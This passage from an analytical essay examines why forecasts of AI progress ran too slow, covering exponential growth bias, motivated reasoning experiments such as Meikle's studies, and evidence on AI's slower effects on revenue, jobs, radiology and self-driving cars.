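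In March 2025, a cautious forecaster might have thought doubling times of seven months and four months equally likely. The first implies seven hours by November 2026, and the second implies 32 hours. The midpoint, counted in doublings, is 15 hours. That would have been a sensible forecast at the time, but it is only a little over half of METR's figure.

Extrapolation looks less reliable for AI's performance at work. Naam calculates that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Caution about those tasks may have been justified, even though caution about benchmarks mostly made forecasts less accurate.

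Good reasons for caution don't justify every low forecast. A forecaster who thinks growth may slow should lower the median somewhat and widen the range a lot, because growth might also continue or speed up. Many of the forecasts that failed were both low and confident. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which left very little room for being wrong about a slowdown.

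### How much the bias explains

Meikle's participants had to guess without a calculator, but AI experts can use a spreadsheet, and anyone who follows METR's work can read the doubling time in its reports. If the bias were only a failure of mental arithmetic, it shouldn't affect experts' considered forecasts.

Experts have sometimes planned well for exponential growth. According to Meikle, biochemists set out in 1990 to transcribe the human genome within 15 years, although they had managed only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace the work would have taken thousands of years, but they expected computing speed to grow exponentially. They finished in 13 years, almost exactly the time it would take if the amount transcribed doubled every year.

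A calculator solves only part of the problem, though. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separated arithmetic errors from conceptual ones, such as not understanding how exponential growth works, which a calculator can't fix. Participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy, and the amount they would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would improve their answers. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) found that people were also overconfident about their ability to answer exponential-growth questions with a spreadsheet. Earlier experiments found the bias even in people with more mathematical training, and even when correct answers earned money.

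Even so, judging by their own accounts, the experts mainly got the rate of growth wrong, and intuition had little to do with it. Todd knew the trends and picked a rate between them. Most of the revenue forecasters knew that growth was multiplicative but chose too small a multiplier.

People sometimes overestimate fast growth, which is the opposite of what this bias predicts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Computing power grows roughly exponentially, so a general bias against seeing such growth should have made their guesses too low. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts also expected far more growth in carbon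 capture than there was.

The public forecasts slower AI progress than a straight-line projection would give. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the public expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months. Adding another 1.5 hours every eight months would bring it to eight hours in the spring of 2029, but the public's median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2037.

The same calculation gives 2028 for the experts, whose median was 2030. For the superforecasters, both dates are 2028, so only their answers look like straight-line extrapolation. Differences in question wording are unlikely to explain the public's eight-year gap. Most of the public must have either expected progress to slow sharply or not extended the trend at all. The AI researchers who said in each survey that hard mathematics was about 30 years away also seem not to have extended a trend.

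Exponential growth bias therefore plausibly explains the errors of people who try to extend a trend in their heads. It does not adequately explain the errors of experts, who mostly misjudged the rate, or of members of the public who expected AI to stall.

### Whether people can correct the bias

Changing how growth is presented helps people estimate it more than adding data points does. Wagenaar and Timmers found that a series with more data points didn't improve people's guesses. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar got better results by presenting the growth as a decreasing series. About 25% of the people who saw the decreasing series as numbers gave correct answers.

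Doubling times are easier to understand than growth rates. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave one group a percentage growth rate and another a doubling time, and the bias was much smaller in the group with doubling times. Both groups greatly underestimated what reducing fast growth to slow growth would achieve, but the group with doubling times again did better. METR is therefore probably right to report doubling times.

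The pandemic prompted more experiments. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) found that people predicted case numbers better from raw figures than from a graph. The bias was larger in countries where the epidemic was further along, so living through exponential growth doesn't seem to teach people to expect it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that people underestimated growth most when a graph had an ordinary scale and showed a more advanced epidemic. Their predictions were much more accurate on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line.

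*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments, run with Americans in the second half of March 2020, that tested whether correcting the bias also changes people's opinions. Participants in the first experiment guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they hadn't simply thought the epidemic was small. On average, they underestimated its growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

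In the second experiment, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine the number of cases rising at a steady pace, when it was actually doubling every three days. The warning made their guesses more accurate, though still too low, and increased their support for social distancing.

In the third, all participants read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and predicted the number 15 days later. Half of them first made four intermediate predictions, one for every three days. This group's final predictions were 173% higher than the other half's, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. A statistical analysis suggested that the higher predictions accounted for the greater support. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German study, also reports that a short educational message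 reduced the bias and raised support for restrictions.

These results are more encouraging than the earlier research, in which the bias was very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues think the difference may be that the coronavirus was personally relevant and constantly in the news. They cite research from Israel, where people who had lived through very high inflation in the early 1980s were more receptive to information about exponential growth. If personal relevance matters, people who expect AI to affect their jobs might respond better to a correction than people with no particular interest in AI.

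Working in steps corrected the shape of people's forecasts, but the higher predictions weren't necessarily more accurate, because the growth rate changed. Fifteen days at the three-day doubling time is five doublings, or 32 times as many cases. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March, so this method would have predicted 6.4 million by the middle of April. The country didn't reach that number until September, partly because of the measures the participants were supporting.

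When Lammers and colleagues succeeded in correcting the bias, they had told people the doubling time. People forecasting AI have to choose a growth rate themselves, and most of the experts' errors came from that choice. In March 2025, when the time horizon was one hour, a forecaster using the step-by-step method with a seven-month doubling time would have predicted two hours in October, four in May 2026 and eight in December 2026. This would have been clearly better than a straight-line forecast, but METR had already measured about 12 hours by February 2026.

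## Rejecting forecasts because the outcome is unwelcome

Someone who can extend a doubling trend correctly may still reject the answer because they dislike it. A translator, for example, has a reason to look for faults in a forecast that AI will soon do most translation. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it is the other common explanation for forecasts of slow AI progress.

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the standard account. Kunda defines a motive as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning. People may want the correct answer, whatever it is, or a particular answer. Those who want a particular answer search their memories for facts and rules that support it, without realizing that a different wish would have led them to different ones. For example, a student who hopes to do well may recall more successes than failures.

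Kunda argues that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't. Motives should therefore matter most when the evidence is open to interpretation, as it is for any forecast of AI in 2040. Expertise may not reduce this bias much. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) found more motivated reasoning on complex topics, and greater cognitive ability sometimes made it worse.

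### Attitudes that resemble it

People can be optimistic about their own prospects and still expect very fast AI progress. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* surveyed more than 1,500 American workers and found that 24% called AI a direct threat to their own career, while 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. Some of the difference may be wishful thinking, but workers who expect AI to hurt other people's careers don't expect it to stall.

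A strategic forecast is one that the forecaster doesn't believe. The founder of an AI company might promise investors more than the engineers expect, and a union official might play down automation during pay talks. Motivated reasoners, by contrast, believe their own forecasts. A private bet would reveal the difference, because a strategic founder would bet on a later date than the one in the sales pitch.

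It is often reasonable to doubt a forecast because its source profits from it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes inflated valuations and widespread "AI washing" in the industry, alongside real capabilities and substantial revenue. But a reader who distrusts AI companies because of their financial interests should doubt their promises of new medicines as much as their warnings about jobs. A reader who doubts only the warnings is more likely rejecting them because they are unwelcome.

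### Meikle's three experiments

Meikle tested motivated reasoning about AI in the last three studies of his dissertation, all with Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk. In Study 4, he tested whether people would accept what their own assumptions implied. The 802 participants compared the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees, choosing which was ahead and by how much (100, 1,000 or a million times). They then chose how fast computers were improving, from 1% to 250% a year.

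Meikle then showed participants what their estimates implied after 50 years. For example, someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with the conclusion from 1 to 7, averaging 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group.

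He had predicted a wider gap among people who chose growth of at least 50% a year, and found one, with averages of 4.31 and 4.89. Their answers are a better test because at those rates computers overtake humans from any of the starting points offered. At 1% a year, computers that began 100 times behind would still be about 60 times behind after 50 years, and so would pose little threat. But participants picked a growth rate after they knew which species they were comparing with computers, so the people who chose fast growth in the two groups may have been different kinds of people.

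Study 5 had 639 participants and four forecasts, each with a neutral, a pleasant and an unpleasant version. One forecast was that computers or robots would be able to complete most of today's human tasks by 2060. The pleasant version added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and the unpleasant one that it would create mass unemployment. Each participant saw only one kind of version and, before rating each statement, wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it were true.

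In Study 6, Meikle tried to combine motivated reasoning with exponential growth bias. The 909 participants read that by 2018 computers would help people with, or replace them in, 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs, and that this number would then grow by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year. They wrote for three minutes about the good or bad consequences of such a world, then rated a statement that computers would help with, or replace people in, essentially all jobs by a given year.

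| Study | Participants | What they rated | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 802 | Computers compared with humans | 4.29 |
| 4 | | Computers compared with chimpanzees | 4.54 |
| 5 | 639 | Forecasts with an unpleasant consequence | 3.66 |
| 5 | | The same forecasts, neutral wording | 4.16 |
| 5 | | The same forecasts with a pleasant consequence | 4.15 |
| 6 | 909 | Computers replace people, causing poverty | 3.48 |
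| 6 | | Computers help people, creating abundance | 4.09 |

Participants in Study 6 also agreed less when growth was faster, with averages of 3.99, 3.76 and 3.63. Meikle had predicted that agreement would fall more sharply with faster growth if the outcome was unpleasant, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.28). He suggested that a larger sample might reveal one.

The fastest-growth version also contained a mistake. Participants read that computers would reach essentially all jobs by 2055, but 50,000 jobs growing by 50% a year would pass 125 million in 2038. They therefore agreed least with a forecast that, on the study's own assumptions, would come true 17 years early. They may have underestimated the growth, or reasonably doubted that it would last.

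### What the ratings can and can't establish

The differences are small. If one person were drawn at random from each group in Study 4, the person from the chimpanzee group would agree more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For the neutral and unpleasant versions in Study 5, the figure is about 61%.

Wishes may not explain all of the effect in Study 5, because an unpleasant version adds a claim to the neutral one. Suppose someone is 60% sure that computers will be able to do most human tasks by 2060, and 70% sure that mass unemployment would follow if they could. That person should give the combined statement a 42% chance. They might fully accept the capability forecast and doubt only the forecast about its effects.

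The pleasant versions also added a claim, and agreement didn't fall, which supports Meikle. But their claims were easier to accept. Anyone who expects every car to drive itself can readily believe that passengers will sleep or watch films, while the unpleasant version predicted a ban on human drivers, which would need a change in the law.

The pleasant versions did not score higher than the neutral ones, as they should have if people simply believed what they wanted. Laboratory evidence suggests that fear is the stronger influence. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked people to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, but the bias disappeared when the patterns offered a gain. Study 5 fits that result, although a pleasant consequence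 may have raised agreement just enough to offset the drop caused by the extra claim.

Of the three studies, Study 6 is the weakest test of motive because it compares two different forecasts, that computers will help people with their jobs and that computers will replace them. People could rate one as less likely than the other regardless of which outcome they wanted.

Study 4 doesn't add a consequence, but computers overtaking chimpanzees is easier to believe than computers overtaking humans. The participants' own assumptions could in principle account for that difference, but they had picked those assumptions from a short menu, and someone who reaches a startling conclusion from a guess has good reason to doubt the guess. Kunda reports that critics made the same objection to the whole field in the 1970s, when they showed that prior beliefs could explain every result then attributed to motives.

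None of the three studies asked participants for a date. A fall from 4.16 to 3.66 on an agreement scale might correspond to a predicted date two or 20 years later, so the ratings can't be compared with forecasters' errors.

### The 2024 article and later experiments

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) is a six-page article on both biases. According to the University of Kansas, it reports two experiments with several hundred Americans and finds that people reject unwelcome implications even when they predicted the growth rate themselves, which is the idea behind the dissertation's Study 4. But in the university's sample question, people imagine AIs that equal humans in intelligence 20 years from now and rate how positive they feel about that future. None of the dissertation's six studies includes that question, so at least one experiment was probably new or redesigned.

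*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) is the closest later test. In two preregistered studies, Germans read statistics about how well an AI system allocated parking permits, drove cars or predicted which prisoners would reoffend. In all three areas, people were more likely to interpret the figures correctly when the figures suited their attitude to AI. Whether they wanted more regulation of AI affected their interpretation in only some of the areas.

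This is better evidence of bias than an agreement scale, because a set of figures has a correct interpretation. But the researchers measured people's attitudes rather than assigning them, and an attitude includes beliefs as well as wishes. Druckman and McGrath (2018) explain in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that people who reject evidence may be protecting a belief, or may want the truth but distrust the source, and that the two look the same to an observer. The German studies also concerned how well AI performs now, which is easier to judge than how fast it will improve.

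UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in *The Journal of Politics* in which participants read that experts expected AI to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, with different groups given different dates. Only the group that read 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs. Motivated reasoning could explain this, since an imminent loss is the one people would most like to dismiss. But the researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible, which would explain the result without motivated reasoning.

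### Who should be slow and who should be fast

If people's wishes shaped their forecasts, workers would underestimate AI in their own jobs, staff at AI companies would expect fast progress, and well-known sceptics would keep expecting slow progress. There is some evidence for each of these predictions.

Workers worry less about themselves than about others. In the survey behind the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 10% of respondents in 2025 were concerned about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. As with the German survey on structural change, both figures could be accurate.

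George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, compared heavy and light users of AI to test whether workers were in denial about its impact on them. He used a Pew survey from December 2022, in which nearly three in four workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, but only about one in three expected one on themselves. Ford reasoned that if workers were in denial, those with more experience of AI would be less likely to turn general concern into personal concern. Heavy users were instead about 10 percentage points more likely to do so, according to Auto Remarketing's *Phoenix Center study*.

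Ford concluded that experience makes the risk real to people. The result counts against simple denial, but it is consistent with Kunda's version of motivated reasoning. Heavy users may want to believe their jobs are safe as much as anyone does, but they find that belief harder to justify after seeing what AI can do. The survey is old, though, since it took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

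Newer surveys have produced conflicting results. Gallup found that workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think their job was very likely to disappear within five years. The Economic Innovation Group found more worry among people who didn't use AI, as Anthropic had in its 2025 survey.

The German workers who underestimated how automatable their occupations were may have done so for a reason other than wishful thinking. *Human Learning about AI* (2024), a set of experiments, starts from the hypothesis that people predict how well AI will do a task from the features that matter when humans do it. Workers who needed years to master a skill may assume that it is hard for a machine too.

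The wishful-thinking account doesn't fit young Americans well. Earlier Pew Research Center research found that adults under 30 were the age group most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves. Yet in Pew's June 2026 survey, 73% of them expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% expected this in 2026. Young people's pessimism about AI may come from expecting job losses, but even if it doesn't, disliking the prospect didn't stop most of them from expecting it.

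Some specialists in the dangers of AI have forecast especially fast progress, which is evidence against the idea that fear makes people expect slow progress. Most of AI Digest's respondents saw a substantial risk of human extinction from AI, and the AI Futures Project considered the outcome it described in AI 2027 dangerous, yet both groups' forecasts were among the fastest.

Superforecasters also expected AI to match their own work sooner than experts or the public did, although some thought this would reflect the test more than their jobs.

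Evidence is mixed on whether AI company staff's forecasts follow their interests. Anthropic's employees expected far faster progress than the public, as their interests would predict, but AI company employees on LEAP's panel were no more optimistic than its other experts. Among the sceptics, Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, but events soon supported it. Daniel Litt had staked money and a reputation for resisting hype on slow progress, but conceded that he expected to lose his bet.

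A general difference in optimism about technology between experts and superforecasters explains the results of the 2022 tournament better than wishful thinking does. Participants expected too much of climate technology, which most people welcome, and too little of AI, which many fear, but experts were more hopeful than superforecasters about both. It is also hard to see why anyone would dread a machine's success at the mathematical olympiad.

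### Motives that push forecasts up

Wishful thinking can also lead people to predict progress that is too fast. An AI company's value depends on what investors expect its models to do, so founders and employees who own shares gain when people expect rapid progress. Some may knowingly exaggerate, while others may sincerely believe the forecasts that benefit them. Company heads have tended to be slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress, which is consistent with either explanation.

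Concern for status can bias forecasts in either direction. Someone known for predicting that human-level AI is close gains standing if it arrives early and loses face by switching to a later date, and the reverse is true for a well-known sceptic. Forecasts of fast progress probably get more attention, because a single near date makes a better headline than a range from 2027 to 2060.

People who fear a catastrophe also want governments to listen, and a near date makes a warning more urgent. AI 2027 described events moving faster than its writers' median forecast, although they said so and have since reported which of their predictions were wrong. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that these two biases are largely why smart people who care about the truth keep disagreeing, and applies this to people who work on AI risk.

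A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who wanted AGI as fast as possible and those who wanted it never built held very different technical beliefs. Their wishes may have shaped those beliefs, but the beliefs could equally explain the wishes, since someone who thinks AI will be easy to control has less reason to oppose building it.

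A safety researcher may therefore be drawn to a fast forecast by the wish to be heeded and to a slow one by the wish to be safe. A critic can attribute either forecast to a wish, so motivated reasoning is easy to allege and hard to disprove unless a study controls the motive. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists the preconditions for motivated reasoning among the questions psychologists have not yet settled.

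### Separating motive from ignorance

The obvious way to test whether wishes distort forecasts is to pay people for accuracy, but the results can be hard to interpret. If paid forecasts are better, people may have set their wishes aside, or they may have looked up a trend they hadn't known about. Engelmann and colleagues found that higher payments reduced wishful thinking only when effort could make the evidence clearer. Kunda similarly reports that wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better way to reason. Payment might therefore improve forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but it would do little for forecasts of 2060, whether or not wishes had distorted them.

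Giving people information shows how much of their error came from lacking it. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) showed randomly chosen groups of German employers how their estimates of automation in tax and auditing jobs compared with expert assessments, then let them revise. In the earlier experiment with German workers, hearing the expert score raised estimates in the most automatable occupations but left them well below the score. Dislike of the outcome can explain at most the remaining gap, and some of that gap will come from reasonable doubt about the score.

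Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, offer a way to hold information constant. They told one group a politically relevant fact and asked for its opinion. They asked another group what its opinion would be if the same fact were true. In an AI version, one group would learn that time horizons have been doubling every four months, and the other would be asked to suppose it. If the first group gave later dates for human-level AI than the second, it would be resisting a conclusion that the second group drew from the same premise.

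Wording can also change how welcome a finding is without changing the evidence. In *Morally offensive scientific findings*, Clark (2026) ran five experiments in which 7,040 participants read research abstracts that were identical except for how desirable the conclusion was. Participants offended by the conclusion were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible and to deny that evidence could settle the question. A similar experiment on AI could fix the main fault in Meikle's Study 5. Everyone would read the same account of AI progress, ending with either a rise or a fall in wages, and then name the year in which AI will complete a full day's programming task. Because both groups would forecast the same event, the group given the unpleasant ending couldn't be forecasting a less probable one.

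The most direct test would assign the stakes at random. Researchers could promise half the participants $50 if AI passes a set score on a benchmark by the end of the year, promise the other half $50 if it doesn't, and ask everyone how likely it is to pass. Randomisation would make the two halves equally well informed on average, so a difference between their answers would come from the stakes. Researchers would also offer a payment for accuracy, but a coin toss would decide which of the two payments counted, so that nobody could use the forecast to insure against losing the $50.

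Fifty dollars is little compared with a career, so a null result might mean only that the stake was too low. A larger and more realistic stake would be hard to arrange, but some training schemes with more applicants than places already choose people by lottery. Researchers could ask the winners and losers of a lottery for a translation course, for example, how soon they expect AI to translate as well as a professional. The winners would have more reason to hope for a late date. The survey would have to take place before the course began, because what the winners learned about translation could also change their forecasts.

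## Whether slow forecasts were right about AI's effects on the economy

People who expected slow change may have been thinking about pay and jobs rather than test scores. A record score on FrontierMath makes no difference to a nurse or an accountant until an employer uses the technology behind it. Someone who said in 2023 that the economy would look much the same three years later was closer to the truth about these effects than someone who expected mass unemployment. On this view, the slow forecasts did underestimate benchmark progress, but those errors don't matter much to most people.

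This defence fits some slow forecasters better than others. Many members of the public underestimated AI's progress but also expected it to do a lot of harm. In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, 42% of American workers called AI a threat to jobs. They gave no dates, so nobody can score their predictions, but they can't claim to have predicted that the labour market would change little. The defence better fits most economists, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who have worked it out in the most detail.

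### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's effects will take decades to unfold because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt the product happen at different speeds. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, whose effects also took decades, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. In a talk of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave each stage its own measure and its own obstacles.

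| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last stretch from demonstration to product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Learning time and safety concerns |
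| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The argument starts with the gap between what AI can do and how useful it is. Narayanan's example is that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Programming is a harder test of the argument, because AI is strongest there and few regulations hold it back. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology, cited a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents raised the number of lines of code written eightfold, but the number of software releases by only 30%. They argue that AI has mostly sped up writing the code, while engineers also have to decide what to build, check it and answer for it.

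A 30% rise in releases is still large. Few professions have ever increased their output that much in a few years, although a release can be anything from a new product to a one-line fix.

People may also fail to use a useful product. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day, according to an article in the two researchers' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The article also cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. But use of ChatGPT's reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing them automatically. Much of the apparent slowness in adopting them came from a setting that users had to change themselves, and a company can remove that kind of obstacle overnight.

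The case for slow forecasts depends most on the claim that adoption takes decades, which is based on history. Factory owners had to reorganise their plants to benefit from electricity. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Most office work now runs through the internet, but Narayanan sees only small effects on productivity, which took a few decades to appear.

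Some products also improve only by failing in use. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss how this slows development, because companies must wait for data and find people willing to test the products. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes an extreme comparison between the chess program AlphaZero and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. In 2025, after 20 years of development, Waymo still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow.

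The historical comparison is incomplete, because an AI agent may be able to help a firm reorganise itself around AI, whereas electricity couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the argument for slow change is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't show whether the argument is correct.

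Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. When the AI 2027 forecasters asked them what 2027 would look like, they said much like 2025. Benchmark results can't count against their view, so the evidence for or against it has to come from forecasts of effects.

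### Forecasts of effects that have come due

Forecasters have made fewer predictions about effects than about benchmarks, and their errors went in both directions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest respondents) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
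| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest respondents) | About 0.6% |

The revenue forecasts were much too low, even in AI 2027's fast scenario. Epoch AI considered whether AI Digest's respondents had confused annualised revenue, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, with the total for the year. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and two clearly meant the full year, so confusion probably didn't cause the error. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

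Customers were paying twice as much for AI as enthusiasts had predicted, which counts against the view that it is impressive but not useful. But the American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI revenue is only a third of 1% of it, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. AI revenue can therefore exceed forecasts and still be too small to show up clearly in national statistics.

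The same is true of AI's share of work. In the World Bank talk, Narayanan put it at 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours, and the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that AI saves a quarter of the time on the work people use it for. If it also saved a quarter of the time on the 5.7% of tasks in Todd's figure, the gain would be about 1.4%. Over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than half a point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth. The gain could be smaller still, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

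Public concern is the only effect in the table that forecasters overestimated. It started at about 0.4%, and the median respondent expected it to grow roughly fivefold in a year, but it grew by only about half. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems.

A forecaster can predict AI's capabilities well but its effects poorly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, wrote an essay describing AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. Epoch AI suspects that AI Digest's respondents did worse on effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

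### Output and employment

Few forecasters expected AI to have a large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Todd, for example, predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several estimates. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. Karger and colleagues think any effect on the whole economy so far is difficult to separate from its ordinary fluctuations.

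Research on jobs has focused on young workers, and Karger and colleagues describe its early results as conflicting. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was only weakly related to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI. Another study found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen.

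Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found that wages in the exposed jobs had risen while employment fell, as would happen if firms were employing fewer but more experienced people. Another 2025 study found that the shares of American workers in jobs with more or less exposure to AI had stayed broadly stable. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

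AI could easily have a real effect on workers in their early twenties while national employment figures change little. These workers are a small part of the workforce, and employers who need fewer people usually hire less before they dismiss anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about software engineers, citing Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that means roughly 9% fewer jobs than there would have been. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as reassuring, and it is compared with predictions of mass layoffs, but it is a large effect for someone looking for a first job.

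Their evidence on layoffs is stronger. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none said it was. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers laid off. Companies blame AI more readily outside these notices, and 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise it when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

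Forecasts about AI can lead to job cuts before AI itself does. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% said they had made them because of AI they were already using. Some of the executives who cut jobs in anticipation will have overestimated what AI could do for them at the time.

### Self-driving cars and radiologists

Some well-known predictions of AI's effects were much too early. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Andrej Karpathy, who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, recalls in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready, but it took many more years.

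General Motors planned to launch a taxi service in 2019 with self-driving cars from its subsidiary Cruise. In 2018, someone with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology told The Information that wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. The insider's forecast was much more accurate. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but superforecasters on LEAP's panel expect driverless cars to make only 8% of the country's ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030.

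Much of this delay came from the cars, which could complete a demonstration long before they could handle everything that happens on a road. More recently, public acceptance has become an obstacle too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that people resist self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers. The public also expects faster progress on self-driving cars than experts do, according to McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI*. Most of the experts McKinsey surveyed expect systems that still need a driver's attention to dominate the mass market through 2035.

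Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known mistake about jobs when he said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously be better at the work within five years. In 2025, Narayanan told a World Bank audience that the field was projected to grow for decades. He added that this didn't seem to be because anyone had identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. In June 2026, he and Kapoor listed predictions that AI would replace radiologists among the overconfident claims of imminent job losses.

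Hinton may therefore have been roughly right about AI's ability to read scans, though a few years early, and wrong about what it would do to radiologists' jobs. Anyone who took his advice passed up a growing profession. Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors are typical, and note that automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator. That count leaves out jobs that vanished because a new technology removed the need for them, as happened to telegraph operators.

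It is too early to judge other bold predictions. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, and more than three of those years remain.

### What economists expect

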